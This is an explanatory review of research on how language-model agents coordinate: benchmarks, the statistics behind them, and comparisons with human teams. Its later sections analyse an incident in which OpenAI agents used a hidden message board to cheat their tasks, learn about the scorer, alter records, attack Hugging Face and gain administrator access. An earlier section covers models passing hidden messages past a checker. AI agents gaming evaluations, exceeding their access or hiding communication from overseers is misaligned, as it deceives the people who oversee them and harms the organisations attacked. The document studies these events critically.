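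The first of these requirements is close to positive signalling, since a player's messages should be a guide to its moves. Persuasion requires listening, because the other players have to do something they would not otherwise have done. A system that plans its moves well enough can win without much of either. Lowe and colleagues had warned more generally that a system may earn a higher reward than another simply by choosing better actions.

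The finding concerns a 2022 system and is weak evidence of how persuasive newer models are. It is still a good reason not to infer skilled communication from a high win rate.

### Coordination without any messages

Agents can also coordinate without writing to one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten agents in a guessing game. Each agent chose a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or the others' guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

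Ten agents that reason identically will struggle with this game. They all guess lower when the total is too high and higher when it is too low, so the total swings back and forth. Ten identical whole numbers also always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group cannot reach a target such as 137 unless some agents guess differently from others.

Riedl used synergy to measure whether a group was more than a collection of separate agents. Synergy is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. For example, if a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, knowing the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp, but knowing both shows whether it is on. The switches therefore provide one bit of synergy. If two switches always move together, they provide the same information, which is called redundancy.

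For each pair of agents, Riedl measured how well their current guesses predicted their next guesses. He then divided this information into four parts:

I({Xᵢ, Xⱼ}; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two agents' current guesses, and T is the pair's next guesses. Uᵢ is the information that only agent i provides, Uⱼ is the information that only agent j provides, R is the redundancy and S is the synergy. To have enough data, Riedl sorted each guess into only two levels, high or low.

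A second test looks at the group's total error, V:

S_macro = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive value means that the whole group's current error predicts its next error better than one would expect from adding up what the individual guesses predict. Redundancy can push the value below zero even when there is synergy, because the sum counts shared information several times. Riedl compared his test results with those from shuffled data to see how much apparent synergy could arise by chance.

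He ran 200 groups under each of three prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first prompt explained only the game and a basic guessing strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do and to complement them.

Riedl found evidence of synergy under all three prompts. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and those that also thought about the others differed most. After correction for chance, three agents' current guesses together predicted the group's next error only under the third prompt. But the third agent added little to the prediction from the best pair, so Riedl attributes the groups' stability to pairs of agents aligning with the shared feedback rather than to more complicated teamwork. Three other models gave broadly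 similar results, while a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to stop the swings.

The prompts did not significantly change how often the groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a position paper, uses this result to argue that coordination requires a balance between integration and differentiation. The result fits that idea, but it comes from a statistical model of one game. Also, the prompt that made agents differ most did not clearly make them win more.

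The evidence for synergy is also weaker than it looks from some of the p-values. On the test of total error, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of the groups passed individually at the 5% level, which is fewer than expected by chance. The results also depended on the correction used. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and removed steady trends, the pairwise test found synergy under the first two prompts but not the third. When he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that only followed the feedback, only the third prompt passed (p = 0.025). He considers this comparison stricter and more relevant, and attributes the conflicting result to sparse data. Without tests on other tasks, it is hard to be confident about which prompts produce synergy.

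Riedl notes that he used only one task and that measuring mostly pairs will miss synergy among larger sets of agents. He does not claim that the groups outperformed a single agent. He also notes that synergy can arise in very simple systems, so it is not a sign of sophisticated thought.

His agents exchanged no messages, so their coordination must have come from the shared feedback, their prompts and whatever the model already tended to do. A high synergy score in a group that does exchange messages would therefore not show that the messages produced it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the scores of similar groups with and without a message channel.

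### Copies of one model

Thinking alike is a handicap in Riedl's game, but in many other tasks it can look like coordination. Suppose two agents each have to choose one of ten tags for their files. Both run on the same model, which picks one particular tag 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Without communicating, they have a 0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)², or about 64%, chance of choosing the same tag. Two agents choosing entirely at random would agree only 10% of the time. If agents that exchange messages agree 70% of the time, the messages can be credited with about 6 percentage points of that agreement, not the 60 that a comparison with random choice would suggest.

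This may be why two agents on the July board, where most agents ran on one model, seem to have invented mailboxes independently.

Thinking alike may also help explain why the July agents often understood one another's terse messages at once. This makes a message hard to judge by its wording. A reader may dismiss it as too vague to be useful when a copy of the sender would understand it, or may credit it with supplying information that the receiver would have worked out anyway.

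In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) studied how much one instance of a model can convey to another instance of the same model without shared memory. The sender saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. The receiver read the descriptions and tried to identify the target. Both knew the rules, but neither had special training for the game.

Each pair of words appeared twice, with a different target each time, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would therefore succeed 25% of the time. A receiver that always preferred the same word would score 0.

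Shirnin and Kudelya tested seven models on 300 pairs of words. When the sender could write anything, including which word was the target, five models succeeded on more than 90% of the pairs. In a harder version, the sender had to avoid hints that an uninformed reader would recognise, and another AI model checked the descriptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 91.7% of pairs. The next best model succeeded on 64.0%, and the other five on between 4.7% and 38.7%. Some of the low scores had little to do with the receiver. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached its output limit before it finished the descriptions.

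At least one model could thus pass information to a copy of itself in text that looked ordinary to the checker. The receiver may not have needed to be a copy, since any capable reader who knew the rules might have found the hint. Shirnin and Kudelya therefore also paired three different models with one another. These pairings succeeded on 40% to 83% of the word pairs, mostly well above chance, so different models could understand many of the same hints.

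Copies of the same model scored 100%, but this comparison exaggerates their advantage. The researchers used only 30 pairs of words, chosen because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies. Copies probably do understand one another better, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The agents were also told to convey a hidden answer, so the study is not evidence that agents do this in ordinary work.

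Researchers can also test coordination by replacing half of a group's agents with another capable model. If the group works just as well, its success doesn't depend on the agents being copies of one model. If it does worse, the new model may just be weaker at the task, so researchers should also test a group made up entirely of that model.

Researchers can also give one agent a fact that the others could not guess. For example, they might damage one of two files at random and tell only the sender which one. Without a message, even a receiver that thinks exactly like the sender will choose the damaged file half the time. If the receiver almost always avoids the damaged file when the message arrives, but does no better than chance when the message is missing or comes from another run, the message must have changed its choice.

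## How well do agents coordinate in controlled tests, and against what human standard?

In recent tests, groups of agents often exchanged sensible messages and still failed their shared task. They did much better than a single agent on some kinds of work and much worse on others. How they compare with human teams is mostly unknown, because only two of the tests described here included human teams, both in small pilots.

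The tests also used older models than the agents on the July board did. The newest models tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the tests covers GPT-5.6 Sol or the main model that ran the July agents.

### Splitting information among agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks in which each agent holds only part of the data, so the agents have to communicate. In one of the simplest, each agent gets a list of numbers, and every agent has to submit the largest number across all the lists.

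The tasks have three levels of difficulty. On level I, one agent can collect partial answers from all the others and combine them. On level II, agents depend mostly on their neighbours, as when they compute a running total across their lists. Level III includes tasks such as sorting, where any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's data.

Each group had 2 to 100 agents, all running on the same model, that communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. The agents decided what to send and to whom, though their instructions hinted at the structure of the task. There were 1,620 runs in total across three models.

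Liu and colleagues measured four things in a group of N agents:

- **Success:** S = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = y*], the share of agents whose answer ŷᵢ equals the right answer y*. A run is successful only if S = 1, so every agent has to be right.
- **Partial correctness:** P = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ, where qᵢ rates agent i's answer from 0 to 1. For sorting, for example, it reflects how much of the list is in the right order.
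- **Cost:** the number of tokens that all agents write, divided by the number of rounds.
- **Message density:** D = Σᵢ mᵢ / N(N − 1), where mᵢ is the number of messages agent i sends. A density of 1 means one message on average from each agent to each other agent.

| Model | Success | Success on levels I / II / III | Partial correctness | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 36.9% | 62.0 / 35.1 / 11.7% | 47.1% | 0.82 |
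| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.9% | 27.4 / 14.5 / 8.8% | 38.3% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8.2% | 20.7 / 2.9 / 1.0% | 19.8% | 0.25 |

All three are open-weight models from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 coordinate. Qwen3 wrote about 2.7 times as many tokens per round as DeepSeek but sent far fewer messages, so most of what it wrote never reached another agent.

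Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between partial correctness and success to losses that occur when agents combine their information. On level I, DeepSeek scored 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for success, and the researchers conclude that its agents collectively held nearly all the information they needed.

The gap has other possible causes. On level I, partial correctness is the share of agents whose answers are close to the right one, while a successful run needs every agent to be exactly right. If each of 20 agents independently had a 95% chance of being right, partial correctness would average 95%, but all 20 would be right in only 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). A single agent answering too early could also make a run fail. The size of DeepSeek's overall gap is unclear because it is 10 points according to the published averages but about 22 when calculated from the partial scores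 for the three levels.

The logs are better evidence of what went wrong. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, and two annotators who reviewed a selection reached a kappa of 0.87. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted answers before they had heard from enough others. In 30% they ended up with different answers, and in 29% an agent received all the data but still got the answer wrong. Some runs had more than one problem. About half of the classified runs succeeded, a far higher share than in the experiment as a whole, so these percentages probably aren't representative of the whole experiment.

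Combining information is therefore a weakness, but the most common failure was answering before collecting all of it. For example, one agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others. A rule against answering before everyone had reported would have helped that agent, but not one that had all the numbers and added them up wrongly.

These failures would be easy to miss in a message log. Agents checked their work in over 95% of runs, whether or not the run succeeded, so seeing them check doesn't help a reader tell success from failure. They also organised themselves efficiently. When looking for the largest number, a group of 20 sent nearly all its messages to Agent 0, which combined the answers, though Agent 0 is also an obvious choice for 20 copies of the same model. On level III, having a leader hurt performance because the leader received more data than it could handle.

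Message density is hard to interpret by itself. DeepSeek's density fell from 2.80 in pairs to 0.14 in groups of 100, which Liu and colleagues see as a sign that agents interacted less when they needed to interact more. But density can fall even when each agent sends more messages, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Each DeepSeek agent sent about 3 messages in a pair and about 14 in a group of 100. A group of 100 could find the largest number at a density of only 0.02 if 99 agents sent their numbers to one agent, which then sent the answer back.

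The study also tested a single agent that received all the data. Running on GPT-OSS-120B, it solved 96.7% of the smallest level I problems, while pairs solved 82.0%. On level III the figures were 80.0% and 41.0%. On level III problems with enough data for 50 agents, the single agent still solved 26.7%, while groups of 50 solved none.

Larger groups did worse partly because the amount of data grew with the group. On level I, the single agent's score fell from 96.7% to 20.0% as the data grew from two agents' worth to a hundred agents' worth, and the groups' score fell by a similar number of points, from 82.0% to 10.0%. The single agent did better at every size, even though a main reason for splitting data among several agents is to avoid the limits of one agent's memory.

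### Acting at the right moment

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes Alem, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Timing matters much more in Alem than in Silo-Bench, where agents can take a few rounds to answer a message without harming the result. Some jobs in Alem need two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, which one agent starts and another has to finish within a short time.

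Each agent has a speciality, such as mining. At every step it can take one action, broadcast up to 400 characters and keep up to 1,000 characters of private notes. It also sees its last eight observations and actions. Tessera and colleagues score groups by the percentage of the maximum reward they earn on ordinary tasks, on coordination tasks and on all tasks together. The scores below are for the hardest setting, where more jobs need all three agents and handovers must be quicker.

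| Group | Ordinary tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 7.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 6.3% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.1% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.9% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
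| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three people, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no training on Alem but coordinated about as well as agents trained on it for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at ordinary tasks but much worse at coordination. It traded with its teammates more than any other model did, but trading alone did not complete the joint tasks.

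Jobs that required all the agents to act at the same moment were especially hard. When agents got no reward for working on a target alone, Gemini earned about 18% of the available reward, and the next-best models earned 9%. Handovers were easier, since the second agent could arrive a little late.

The agents also had a lot of help noticing when they depended on one another. During the game, their observations stated which targets needed more than one agent and how long was left to finish a handover. Gemma 4 31B scored 8.8% on coordination with these cues and an explanation of joint actions, but 0.7% with just a guide to the rest of the game. The main scores therefore measure how well agents carry out joint tasks that have been pointed out to them. On the July board, agents had to discover for themselves that, for example, two of them were about to change the same file.

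### Did a more organised style go with success?

Tessera and colleagues used simple word searches to compare how Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote to their teammates. They searched for instructions, such as sentences beginning with "move" or "give", and for words about the future, such as "next" and "then".

Gemini's messages contained more of both. Gemma's messages were more polite and used more words such as "urgent". Only about 2% of either model's messages contained a question, so there was little discussion. They mostly announced what they were doing and told each other what to do.

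Gemini also coordinated better, but the two models differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about style. The researchers also ran the models with reduced reasoning, which gives a better comparison.

| Model and reasoning | Messages with an instruction | Messages with a planning word | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, high | 73.7% | 59.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini, low | 38.7% | 22.1% | 9.7% |
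| Gemma, on | 52.2% | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemma, off | 62.2% | 37.6% | 5.5% |

When Gemma could not reason before answering, its messages sounded more organised but its score fell. Apart from Gemini at full reasoning, the groups that used more instructions and planning words did worse. Four conditions are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a group can sound more organised while coordinating less well.

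Because a message can contain the word "next" without setting out a plan, Tessera and colleagues also had an AI model label what each message did, without telling it whether Gemini or Gemma had written it. Gemini coordinated timing in 35.7% of its messages and Gemma in 21.7%, which fits a game where agents often have to act together. Gemini also proposed joint targets and assigned actions more often, but on the hardest setting alone those differences could be due to chance.

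These labels are probably more useful than word counts, although nobody compared them with human labels. The labelling model was Gemini 3 Flash, which is related to one of the two models whose output it labelled. It was fairly consistent when it labelled 717 items twice, with a kappa of at least 0.66 for every label. However, it could have made the same mistakes both times. The messages clearly mattered, since Gemini's coordination score fell to 5.3% when its agents could not send any.

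### One agent or several on the same budget?

A group that beats a single agent may just have had more chances to find the answer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares using a fixed amount of computing on one agent with dividing it among several.

Companies' own reports often compare systems with different token budgets. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) says that such reports describe large gains from systems that use many times the tokens of a single agent. Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system is a well-known example, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives its figure as 15 times. A company may be willing to pay that much for a better answer, but the gain could come from the extra tokens rather than from coordination.

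Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the two. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of work. The models worked alone or in one of four group arrangements. In a centralised group, a lead agent directed the others. In a decentralised group, peers debated the answer. A hybrid group had both a leader and messages between peers. In an independent group, the agents never communicated, and the system just joined their results at the end.

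| Work | Single agent | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Groups gained most on financial analysis because the work is easy to divide. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent has to go through each source in turn and may run out of steps.

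In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and craft the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one search and every agent could see the inventory. This left the group with less of its budget for crafting.

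Communication doesn't explain all of the gain in finance. Centralised groups improved on the single agent's score by 81% on average, while independent agents, which exchanged no messages, improved on it by about 57%. Having several agents look at different things was therefore enough to get roughly 70% of the centralised groups' gain.

In addition, the budgets were matched only on the maximum number of steps. The researchers report that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

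Kim, Gu and colleagues derived a rule from their results. They estimated that adding agents helps when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts when it solves more. The threshold comes from a statistical model in which the benefit of adding agents is

b₁ + b₂P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. With b₁ = 0.040 and b₂ = −0.236, the benefit reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to the 45%. But b₁ is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

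Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service conversations, in which agents helped simulated airline, shop or telephone customers while following company policy. They compared a single agent with a group in which one agent talked to the customer, a second used the database and a third advised on policy. They published their plan in advance and limited how many tokens each group could write, based on how many the single agent had used.

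The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 44). It trailed even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the group at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

This is strong evidence against that particular group, but the group's design was flawed because the agent in charge could not see descriptions of the database tools. About three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. They also used relatively small models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the tied case, the group gained 10 points when a different model played the customer.

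Other matched comparisons that Yang and Shi review mostly favour single agents too. In a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela, for example, a single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest.

### When teams have to share what they know

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides software and data tasks among three agents so that they cannot do one another's jobs. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit the work. An executor does the work but sees only a summary of the requirements. A verifier decides whether the result is good enough. In the single-agent version, one agent can do everything.

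| Model | Single agent compared with team |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Team 2.2 points better (37.8% against 35.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Team 20.0 points better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Team 16.7 points better |
| GPT-5.4 | Team 15.6 points better |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Team 12.2 points better |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Team 4.4 points worse |
| Gemma 4 31B | Team 5.6 points worse |

The tests covered 13 models, and Opus 4.7 did best in both versions. TeamBench controls what each agent can see and do but not how much computing it uses, so some of these gains may come from extra computing.

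Verifiers were a major weakness. In a part of the study that mixed models from different companies, they approved 49% of the work that an automatic grader failed. Some just repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. In a message log, these verifiers' approvals would look like the result of careful checking.

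Information also got lost between agents. The planners' messages contained 79% of the important terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the executors then did. The true loss may be smaller, since an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording.

In a larger set of 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, teams did no better than single agents overall. Teams scored 15.7 points higher on the 20% of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest, and 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where it had scored highest. Kim, Kim and colleagues conclude that using a team improves performance when a single agent does poorly and reduces it otherwise.

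Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Suppose the same agent did all 155 tasks twice, with some luck involved each time. Many of its lowest first scores would be partly due to bad luck, so it would usually do better on those tasks the second time, and worse on the tasks where it had first scored highest. The 45% rule has the same problem. Yang and Shi dealt with it by estimating each model's ability from other kinds of task, but their results were then too uncertain to tell whether the benefit of a group declines as models improve.

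### Do generally stronger models coordinate better?

Mostly they do, but with a notable exception, and the tests make it hard to separate coordination from skill at the work itself.

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared their models' results with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Models with higher scores did better both alone and in groups, and results improved steadily across the tested range of 42 to 71. A group of strong agents may do well just because each agent is good at its own part, so this finding is only indirect evidence about coordination.

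Alem scores coordination separately from ordinary tasks. On the hardest setting, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.71 across all 13 models and about 0.85 across the 11 open-weight models. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Models that did better at ordinary tasks therefore usually coordinated better too. But Tessera and colleagues emphasise that skill at ordinary tasks does not guarantee coordination, and GPT-5.4 is a good example.

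Both kinds of task in this comparison come from the same game, so a model that reads the map badly will do poorly at both. That would produce a correlation even if coordination were a completely separate skill. Model size alone was a poor predictor of coordination. Qwen3.5 122B scored 8.3%, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3.5 27B at 8.1%.

Tessera and colleagues tested six teams that each mixed three models. All six scored lower on coordination than the average of their three models when each worked with copies of itself. The gap averaged 3.3 points, though five of the teams scored higher than that baseline on ordinary tasks. Sharing a model with teammates may therefore explain some of agents' success at coordination. However, six teams is a small sample, and the assignment of roles also affected results, with one team's coordination score rising from 5.0% to 8.6% when its members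 swapped roles.

### What human teams have done

Researchers have long used games to study how machines cooperate with one another and with people. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and must hand over ingredients at the right time. Such games are good tests of prediction and timing, but they provide little evidence of how well agents organise work through long messages.

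Other AI systems can also outperform language models at these games. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) still did better than planners based on language models in most kitchens of a cooperative cooking game.

The human team in Alem was three of the researchers, who played one session on the easiest setting and one on the hardest. They read the same rules as the agents, had no practice round and played the same world as the agents' first game. They scored 28.3% on coordination on the easiest setting, compared with 18.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 18.9% on the hardest, compared with Gemini's 17.5%.

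The second result does not establish human-level coordination, although Gemini's 95% interval, 13.5% to 21.5%, includes the human score. That score comes from a single session, which gives little idea of what people usually score. The players chose to end the session after 455 steps, while Gemini's games on this setting lasted about 1,100 steps on average, so Gemini had much longer to find and complete joint tasks.

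The conditions also differed in ways that probably helped the people. They could talk freely and remember the whole session, while agents were limited to 400 characters per step and had only their notes and last eight turns. The people also took turns at one keyboard, so they could probably see one another's part of the map. They were researchers on the project, so they may have known the game better than other beginners would.

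TeamBench has a larger human pilot, with 18 people and 40 sessions. Participants worked alone, with two agents, or in teams of three with the same restrictions as the agents. Teams typically took 26 minutes and 39 recorded actions, compared with 11 minutes and 6 actions for people working alone. People working with agents typically took 3 minutes and 2 actions, and mostly approved what the agents had done. Participants could choose their tasks, so some of these differences may reflect the tasks they chose.

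The pilot's findings are mainly about how people worked, not how often they succeeded. Team members often blamed time pressure and missing information for their problems and rarely blamed poor checking. Kim, Kim and colleagues contrast this with the agents, which approved much failing work. But the evidence about people comes from a survey, and someone who missed an error may not know about it. When people checked the work for a pair of agents, 16 of 17 approved it, although its average partial score was only 79%.

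### A fair comparison with people

Neither pilot shows how often a good human team would succeed at the agents' tasks. None of the tests described here had readers compare human and agent messages without knowing which were which.

A fair test could start from Silo-Bench. Five people would each get one fifth of the data, and so would five agents. Both groups would have the same instructions and the same simple software for calculations. The people would sit in separate rooms and communicate only through the text channel the agents use, with the same limits on the length and number of messages. They should also be able to reread recent messages, as the agents can.

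Time is harder to equalise between agents and people. An agent can read a page in seconds, while a person given unlimited time can think about each message for an hour. Researchers could run the test twice, once with the same number of rounds for both groups and once with the same number of minutes. If agents do better only in the second test, their advantage may be speed rather than better coordination.

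The test should include human teams of strangers and human teams that have practised together. Copies of one model already share many habits, so using only strangers would set a weak standard. Practised teams would show how much people gain from developing their own conventions. Individual people and single agents should also do the whole task alone, because a group can win by having better members.

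Such a test would need many more people than the pilots had. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

groups. If human teams succeed 60% of the time and agents 75%, that is about 150 groups on each side, or 750 people in teams of five. Scoring partial success and giving both sides the same problems could reduce the number, but three people and one session would still be far too few.

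Once the groups have finished, readers could score both sets of logs blind, using the marks of sophistication described earlier. Silo-Bench messages would suit this better than the July board's, since both people and agents could write short, plain sentences about numbers. The researchers could then check whether the groups with the highest-scoring messages also got the right answer.

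## Why do researchers call such coordination a capability milestone, and does it show general capability?

Nobody has compared the July agents with a human team under fair conditions, so the people who call their coordination a milestone are judging from the records. Some of their claims are about what the group achieved, others are about what the agents were willing to do, and a few are about intelligence.

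### What the researchers said

Eric Wallace of OpenAI described the incident in a conference talk, transcribed in *OpenAI's BOMBSHELL Hack* (Shapira, 2026). He began by calling it "the most qualitatively interesting example of AI capabilities" he had ever seen.

Wallace's best-known phrase has been quoted in two versions. SC Media has "Cambrian explosion in intelligence", while *The AI robots have a secret message board* (Shapshak, 2026) has "almost this kind of Cambrian explosion in communication and intelligence". (The original Cambrian explosion was the fairly sudden appearance of most major groups of animals more than 500 million years ago.) The longer version is more cautious because it includes "almost" and puts communication first. Wallace added that agents working together were sometimes "far more capable than they could do by themselves". His example was that once one agent had found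 a way into a system, the others could use it too. He seems to have meant mainly that the group could do more, which doesn't require any single agent to have become more intelligent. His quoted remarks give no figure for the gain.

According to Nextgov, Michael Dalton, who gave the talk with him, said that groups of agents can already run coordinated hacking campaigns without people directing each action, and that attackers will soon use such "agent collectives" on purpose. This practical conclusion depends only on the group's success, not on what explains it.

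Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent working alone probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, including building solvable versions of many impossible tasks, getting information about the scorer, and developing tools for altering records. They don't compare the agents' coordination with that of people.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in a post giving her personal views. She listed five surprises: the number of agents, the amount of unsanctioned messaging, the agents' real reason for attacking Hugging Face, their willingness to risk their own tasks for others, and their efforts to alter records. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier.

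Her figure is an impression of distance, not a probability or a measure of ability. The dimensions she names are the scale of the activity, cooperation between agents, the ambition and time span of their misaligned goals, and deceptiveness. She calls these propensity dimensions, although she also had the agents' feats in mind. A model could therefore move a long way along her scale by becoming more willing to help other agents, without getting better at anything. In a separate forecast about ability, she said that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months.

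Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 472* (2026) that he expects more capable agents to find ways to communicate more often, and that this is among the things that worried him most about the July board and the German wiki. Both cases fit his view, but two incidents involving one company's agents can't establish a trend across models.

None of these statements uses the term "human-level" for the coordination. The nearest comparisons come from an interview with Cotra, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, compares agents that risked their tasks to marooned soldiers who volunteer to try an escape route first, and he calls the coordinators middle management. But he also calls the agents "subhuman". Shapira, reacting to the same incident, speaks of a "superhuman intelligence". Patel and Shapira can disagree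 about whether the same agents are above or below human level because neither is reporting a measurement.

### The case for a milestone

Cotra's argument starts from how quickly the cheating changed. A year earlier, she says, an agent might spend minutes finding the tests for its software and editing them so that the software passed. In METR's study of early 2026, the most ambitious cases lasted hours and involved one agent. The July agents worked on their projects for days, and Cotra thinks they would have been willing to spend weeks.

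The case for a milestone can rest on four claims about how the agents coordinated: they continued work after the agents that began it had stopped, divided labour, made rules when they needed them, and took risks for one another. If all four claims are true, the size of a project no longer depends on one agent's budget or memory, just as a company can finish a bridge that no employee could build alone.

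Each claim has decent evidence behind it, but each also has a less impressive explanation.

### Work that outlasts a run

The handover from PHASEONE10841 to PHASEONE[big] is a simple example of agents continuing one another's work. The automatic alerts are a better example because agents improved them over several generations. The first alerts showed only that something had read an agent's answer, while later ones included parts of the command the scorer ran. Cotra sees a "real arc of improving scientific progress" in this.

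The work may also have passed from one model to another. According to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report on the incident, agents running on a different model found the earlier messages on 19 July and built on them. These agents then replaced their tasks with easier versions, which the earlier group had tried and failed to do.

If the later agents succeeded because of the old messages, this is strong evidence for the milestone, since they would have completed the first group's project. But Cotra only guesses that they got the idea from the board. By then they had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, which may have made the last step much easier. OpenAI could test whether the messages mattered by running the newer model on the same tasks with and without them.

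Any storage that nobody clears will preserve what agents write, so the agents' own contribution was to leave useful notes and look for notes left by others. Training may have encouraged both. According to Cotra, OpenAI's report says that the company trained agents to collaborate through an approved tool. She also reads it as suggesting that some training runs rewarded agents for using the package service as a message board. If so, the July agents' eagerness to join the board could be a habit. She doesn't think habit explains everything, because the agents had never carried out a plan like the July one in training.

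### Divided labour, or many tries

Within an hour of the first post on the July board, an agent suggested a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks without solving it. Most agents on the board couldn't check whether the method worked, because their own tasks were impossible. But one agent with a solvable task got the real answer and told the others that it matched the one the method produced.

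This is a good example of agents combining what each had. One agent had the idea and another had a solvable task, and together they established something that an agent with an impossible task could not have confirmed alone.

On their first two visits, the investigators weren't sure how much of the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was functional and how much was what Cotra calls "weird play-acting". She says this became clear on the third visit, when they could trace projects from one agent to the next. For example, they could see that one agent had proposed a project, that 21 others had worked on it, and what those agents had found. More than a dozen agents contributed to one technique for altering records.

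Still, a group can achieve much more than its members without being well organised. Suppose a project needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 2% chance of making each one. A lone agent has a 0.02³ chance of making all three, or 8 in a million. Even if 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes all three is only about 1%. If they post their discoveries on a shared board, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the group will almost certainly make all three.

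In this example the board makes an enormous difference, although the agents only post their findings and read each other's posts. Wallace could therefore be right that the models were sometimes far more capable together, even if nobody had divided the work well.

The number of runs may also help explain how the board started, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only one had to think of leaving a message. But another agent had started a different board about five hours earlier, so the idea can't have been extremely rare.

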